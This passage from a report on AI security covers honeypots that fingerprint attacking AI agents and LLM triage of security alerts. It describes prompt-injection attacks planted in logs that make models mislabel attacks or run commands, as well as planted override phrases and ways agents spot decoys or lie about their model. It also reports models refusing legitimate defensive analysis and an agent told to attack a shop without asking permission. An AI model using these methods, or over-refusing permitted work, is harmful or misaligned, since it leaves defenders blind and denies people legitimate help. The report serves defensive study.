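Wiz found the same method on its own honeypots, where the program installed a cryptocurrency miner and returned the output of its commands in the description of a fake tool. The method is therefore not unique to the three addresses InferD recorded.

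Someone was also improving the program. The earlier version came from one address on a mobile network in Tunisia. Three days later, a larger version came from two addresses at a cloud company in Germany. It could also collect credentials from Microsoft's cloud and search Kubernetes clusters. The versions shared most of their code, and requests from all three addresses included the same unusual text identifying the software. This suggests a shared tool, but two groups could have been using it.

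InferD had no signature for the program but still flagged all 601 requests, because it checks for general signs such as encoded code or a command in an unexpected field. However, this result doesn't show how many false alarms the check would raise on a real gateway, where engineers submit commands for legitimate reasons.

### How a visitor can recognise a decoy

Hammouchi and Lenzini present the deployment as a test of the software, and eight weeks of data from one server cannot show how common any kind of attack is. Nobody used their honeytokens (false keys), but this is weak evidence about key theft because they had not yet placed the keys where thieves look for leaked ones.

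Careful visitors may also have recognised the decoy and left. They could test whether InferD reasons by asking it a question with a known answer. GreyNoise's honeypots received 2,024 requests to count the letter r in "strawberry", which would work as such a test even if the senders only wanted to identify the model. InferD also answers within milliseconds, whereas a real model usually needs seconds. Its replies eventually repeat. If it picks at random from 50 replies, nine requests are more likely than not to produce a repeat, although the varied details partly disguise this. An attacker can also tell the server to contact an outside address and check whether it does.

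AI agents can also make such checks. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an AI attacker called Rouxii identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions included clues for recognising them, and 19% without those clues. Attackers can look for such clues in InferD's public code. Public honeypots are therefore likely to record careless attackers more often than careful ones.

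### Telling agents from people and scripts

A honeypot can also test whether a visitor is a script, a person or an AI agent. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, planted instructions in a decoy server, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions and answer a simple question. An ordinary script cannot understand the question, so a sensible answer suggests a person or an AI agent. They used response time to separate the two, because a person needs longer to read and reply.

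Such agents were very rare in their data. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, counted 16,629,593 interactions up to December 2025. Only 14 passed the test with planted instructions, about one in 1.2 million, and 3 of those also answered quickly enough to count as confirmed agents. The figures predate the agent intrusions of 2026 and leave out any agent that recognised the instructions as a trick and ignored them.

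That omission has probably become more serious. Pasquini and colleagues planted instructions in a decoy and let agents attack it 30 times. No agent gave the true name of its model. In the 21 runs they could analyse, every agent recognised the planted text as a prompt injection, and 12 concluded that they were in a honeypot or trap. The agents still sent 27 messages to the address in the instructions, though most were useless or false. Planted instructions can still expose an agent, but they may also warn its operator.

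Pasquini and colleagues developed decoys that ask for information as part of a normal procedure. One of them offers access keys for electrical substations. To get the keys, a visitor has to name the model it uses and write several short documents, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing a change. The system accepts the name if it is plausible, and otherwise compares the writing with samples from known models. On two such decoys, the system picked the right model out of 15 in 90–92% of runs. Most of this success came from agents naming their model, since the writing alone identified the right one only about half the time.

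Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Some harnesses shorten passwords before the model reads them, so an agent may try to log in with the shortened version. The decoy also delays a reply for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and checks whether several requests arrive together or one after another. These signs correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

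Attackers can tell their agents to lie about which model they are. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a false name, the models gave the correct name in 8% of runs, down from 95%. A classifier still identified the correct model from its writing 77% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction. But the classifier had samples from all six models on the same tasks, and defenders would not have such samples if an attacker used a new or modified model.

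The experiments included no human attackers, so they show how well the decoys distinguish one agent from another, but not how well they distinguish agents from people. A small deployment on the internet has recorded real agents, including a DeepSeek model in a harness that the researchers had not tested, but they don't report how many agents it recorded.

### Does reconnaissance predict an attack on a particular organisation?

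Scans are almost useless for predicting who will be attacked, because scanners contact nearly everyone. Suppose 1,000 organisations have a public AI server and attackers will break into 20 of them next month. If all 1,000 have been scanned, each organisation's risk is still 2%.

More selective behaviour is better evidence of a coming attack. Suppose visitors return to test keys at 18 of the 20 future victims and at 49 of the other 980 organisations. An organisation that notices such a visit then has about a 27% chance (18/67) of being a future victim. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the real risk. Honeypots cannot supply them, because they record what happens to decoys and not what later happens to real servers nearby.

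Decoys can help predict which software attackers will target. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the security company's network of AI decoys. A serious LiteLLM flaw was disclosed on 10 April, and the first attempts to exploit it arrived within five days. Over six weeks, eight addresses sent almost 600 requests, which progressed from simple probes to attempts to run commands. Any organisation with an exposed LiteLLM gateway could have used that information to decide what to fix first, even if nobody had yet contacted its own server.

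Decoys may give only a few hours' warning. In Cohen and Fogel's data, two to eight hours passed between scan and test, which is enough time to close an exposed port automatically but perhaps not enough for a team that reviews its alarms once a day.

Occasionally a decoy reveals the intended victim. In one case at Zenity, an intruder used a decoy AI server to run an autonomous hacking agent against a French online shop, with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. These instructions were much stronger evidence than a scan because they named a target. But the target was the shop, not the defender who received the evidence, so it could help the shop only if someone passed it on. A decoy that ran a real model would reveal more about such plans, but it might also help carry them out.

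An attacker who has already chosen an AI company to target may never touch a public decoy. They can read the company's papers, buy a stolen key or, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, enter through a service that the company offers to everyone. Honeytokens and honeypots inside the company's own systems are more likely to detect this intruder, but by then the attack is under way.

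## Does it help to have AI models read the alarms and logs?

A company's sensors can raise thousands of alarms a day, far more than its staff can examine. Security companies now sell language models that do the triage a junior analyst would otherwise do. The models read the alarms first, close the harmless ones, and pass on those that might indicate an attack.

### From alarm to analyst

A typical system works in four steps:

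1. Software collects the alarms from host, network and account sensors in one place.
2. It groups alarms that concern the same person, machine or program, and adds context, such as who owns the machine and whether that person is on call.
3. A language model reads each group with the log entries behind it, sometimes searches for more, and judges how likely an attack is.
4. The system closes the groups that the model considers harmless, and a person examines the rest, starting with the most suspicious.

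In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a system that uses an AI model to judge security alerts at a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. On an average day, about 422,500 events set off 4,732 alarms, which the software combined into 85 alerts for the model.

Software can group the alarms without a language model. Canale's software gives each person, machine and program a risk score *r* between 0 and 1, and a new alarm with weight *w* raises the score to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). Suppose a new shell on a data worker has a weight of 0.4, an odd use of the worker's credentials 0.4, and a connection to an unfamiliar address 0.3. None of them reaches the alert threshold of 0.7 alone, but together they raise a score of 0 to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.75. Canale also let risk spread between linked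 items, such as an account and its owner's laptop. Among attacks that crossed several systems, this raised the share found from 62% to 81%, with at most ten false alarms a day.

The language model then acts as a second detector that checks only what the first one flagged. In Canale's test, Gemini 4 and a smaller Gemini model removed about 90% of the false alarms. But Gemini 4 also dismissed every alert for 31% of the attacks the sensors had found, and the smaller model did so for 44%. At those rates, the 9.9 true and 10,000 false daily alarms in the earlier example would fall to about six true and 1,000 false, raising precision from 0.1% to only about 0.6%.

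A better model could improve both figures, but it can't rank events that the sensors didn't record or the rules didn't flag. In that test, the sensors and grouping software had found only 39 of the 73 attacks before the model read anything. Without the logs of running programs, one version of the grouping software found 28% of attacks instead of 72%. Canale's most complete system found 88% of attacks of the types he had tuned its rules for, but only 17% of attacks of other types. A company with poor logs would probably gain more from improving them than from buying a better model to read them.

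### Hugging Face's experience

Hugging Face says its model-based triage linked the signals that exposed the July 2026 intrusion, but too late to contain it over the weekend.

Hugging Face then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. It writes that the agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

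The saving is plausible, since one person who spent a minute on each event would need over 280 hours. But these are Hugging Face's own statements, and no second team analysed the same log without the agents for comparison. The company also has not published how many mistakes the agents made. The analysis left some questions open, such as whether leftover files were test code or real rootkits.

### When hosted models refuse

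Hugging Face first tried leading models through their providers' APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data, including the stolen credentials, inside Hugging Face. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

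In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that defenders cannot risk having their tools refuse to analyze malicious files during an attack. Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models because it runs a platform for sharing them. But SC Media quotes another practitioner, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who still uses an older Claude model because newer ones more often block legitimate analysis of attack code.

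Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured such refusals on 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 18.9% of those about incident response. They refused no requests for log analysis. Hugging Face's experience may have differed because its logs were full of attack code.

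The models refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement, and 13.7% of the same requests once the researchers removed it. These models are too old to show how often current ones refuse. Providers still face the problem that attackers can make the same claim, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer their most capable models for security work to organisations they have vetted, so a company that wants to use one in an emergency has to apply beforehand.

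### How accurate is the triage?

Models do well when someone has already found the relevant evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave four models 135 alerts, each with a recording of the network traffic involved. GPT-5 correctly judged 98% of the first 100 alerts and 97% of the other 35, but it missed one of the five real attacks in the smaller set.

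Full investigations were harder. The researchers gave 11 models 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which machine the intruder had used first. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, got an average of 82% of the questions right per incident, but got every question right in only 8 incidents. One mistake often led to others. For instance, a model that failed to extract a malicious file from the traffic could not answer later questions about it. Some weaker models also invented evidence.

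Analysts usually have to find the evidence themselves. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 could do this. They used 1,247 alerts recorded during a four-day simulated attack, 225 of which were part of the attack. The model received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding logs. The researchers compared five common ways of organising its work, and each missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The simplest method, a few searches followed by a decision, did best.

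The model often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may simply mean that the model searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. Asking the model to review its own decisions made it less accurate. With one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and with another it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

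Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion, another challenges that conclusion without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. *CORTEX* (2025) had already proposed separate agents for planning an investigation, gathering evidence and reaching a decision. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts, and the deciding agent overturned 31 conclusions, all correctly.

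Canale instead limited which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to a person, and the model could close others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulations, 102 of the 127 attacks that the sensors found reached a person regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, but it missed four attacks in three new simulations.

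The table compares these results. Canale's figures are for whole attacks, each of which may set off several alerts, and include only attacks that the sensors detected.

| Test | Model and method | Attacks passed on | False alarms passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajodia and colleagues, 100 alerts with evidence supplied | GPT-5 | 96% | 0% |
| The same alerts | GPT-4o mini | 86% | 36% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, 1,247 alerts, model searches for evidence | GPT-4.1, a few searches | 60% | 0.1% |
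| The same alerts | GPT-4.1 with AIDA | 97% | 1.2% |
| Canale, one simulation | Gemini 4, free to close any alert | 69% | 10% |
| Canale, first three simulations | Gemini 4, with limits | 100% | 33% |

AIDA's result is less impressive than it looks, because two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that passed on every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, catching 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, which came from service scanning and an attempt to gain higher permissions. It found 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second simulated attack with more varied methods, but that is a small sample.

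Training a model for triage can also teach it to dismiss too many alerts. Canale trained a small model with rewards of 1 for closing a false alarm, 0 for passing on a false alarm, −1 for closing a real attack and 0.5 for passing on a real attack. If the chance of an attack is *p*, the average reward is 1 − 2*p* for closing the alert and 0.5*p* for passing it on. Closing therefore gives the higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, although most security teams would want to see an alert with a 39% chance of being real. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts for attack types it had not seen. Afterward, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. Canale considers the reward a likely explanation but did not prove it.

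The field studies describe how people use these tools but don't measure whether the tools improve detection. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands or improve their writing, and made the important decisions themselves. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts on security forums up to September 2025. Practitioners reported that the models saved time, but they limited how much the models did alone because they doubted the models' reliability and had to check the answers.

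### Text written by the attacker

Attackers write part of what the model reads. A web server's log, for example, records the address a visitor requested and the name of their browser, and the visitor can put any text in either. This allows prompt injection through the log. In *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour lists the possible results: the model may dismiss a real attack, investigate a false trail, fail to finish its analysis, or misuse its tools.

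Crude attempts to mislead a model with text planted in logs often fail. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that direct orders to call an entry harmless never worked on GPT-4o mini, but false claims of authority made it label 68% of malicious entries harmless. Telling the model that log fields were untrusted data reduced this to 15%. Summaries were more vulnerable, and text that imitated the log's structure made 96% of them omit or play down the attack. With the best defence tested, 27% still did.

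Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report that attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models, compared with 26.6% for Pandey and Bhujang without defences. The two studies used different attacks and measures of success, so neither figure is a general rate. When Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, stricter instructions and output checks, 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

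Filters that look for instructions are unlikely to stop a plausible lie. Canale's simulated attacker wrote innocent explanations for suspicious activity, saw the model's verdict and tried again. Gemini 4 closed 17% of the attacks it would otherwise have escalated, or 8% with limits on what it could close. The attacker hid none of its seven attacks on the complete system, because each also set off an alert whose text the attacker could not influence. Real attackers seldom see the verdict, but seven attempts are too few to show that the system is safe.

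Defenders can check such explanations against records that an intruder cannot write. If a command is labeled as part of an approved repair, software can look for the approval in the company's release system. Defenders can also require the model to cite log entries for its conclusion and have software confirm that the entries exist. In Canale's tests, the Gemini models missed some evidence but never cited a nonexistent event.

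A model that reads logs should have as few permissions as possible, because an attacker could plant commands in the logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that could read cloud logs and run commands to fix faults. When told to fix problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted commands exactly as written, but Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. Telling the models not to carry out fixes stopped most of them, but Llama still ran the commands 30% of the time. Removing a model's ability to run commands is more reliable than telling it not to run them.

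### What it costs

AIDA cost about 11 cents and took 12.7 seconds per alert with GPT-4.1. Checking the 10,000 daily alarms in the earlier example would cost about $1,100 a day. People would need more than 800 hours to check the same alarms. If AIDA kept the error rates from its main test, it would forward about 127 alarms a day, of which nine or ten would be real. A team that can examine 100 alarms a day could almost keep up.

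Having a model read every event would be far more expensive. The smaller Gemini model cost about $0.0008 per alert, so reading 10 million events a day separately would cost $8,000 a day. Gemini 4 would cost about $90,000 a day. Companies therefore need cheaper detectors to select what the model reads, and the model can't catch attacks that those detectors miss.

A model on the company's own hardware avoids the charge per alert, but in Canale's test a dedicated GPU cost about $190 for two days, while Gemini 4 cost $2. At those prices, the GPU would be cheaper only above roughly 7,500 alerts a day. A company may still want to run its own model for the reasons Hugging Face gives.

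### What may happen without a person?

Software can also act on an alarm, for example by disconnecting a machine or cancelling a key. In one of Canale's simulations, automatic action contained 17 attacks, after a median of 8.9 minutes. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks, but after a median of 28.7 minutes. The extra time could matter a great deal to an AI company, since copying a terabyte of weights can take only 13 minutes over a fast connection.

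About 2 of the 16 automatic actions a day affect harmless activity. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the software shuts down. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is right, *D* the further damage an intruder would do before a person responded, and *W* the harm of a wrong shutdown. Acting at once is better than waiting for a person if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*).

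Suppose an intruder would do $20,000 of further damage and that any of these actions would prevent it:

| Automatic action | Harm if the alarm is false | Chance of a real attack needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one data worker | $200 | 1% |
| Pause a test of AI agents | $5,000 | 20% |
| Shut down the public API | $1,000,000 | 98% |

Canale's system got 14 of 16 actions right (88%), which would meet the standard for the first two actions but not the third. But his simulated company of 200 people had about 49 attacks a day. A real company would have far fewer, so a much smaller share of the system's actions would be correct, and even pausing a test might not be justified.

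Attackers could also trigger automatic shutdowns by planting log text that makes the model raise a false alarm. A company can reduce this risk by choosing automatic actions that are easy to reverse, limiting how many the software may take per hour, and ending each one after a set time unless a person confirms it.

Hammar, who helped develop a model that recommends responses, says in Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations* that completely autonomous response is unrealistic in the next few years because networks, attacks and regulations differ too much between organisations. OpenAI's rule that staff pause agents unless they can clear an alarm within 30 minutes is a compromise, but it could still be too slow to stop a theft that takes 13 minutes.
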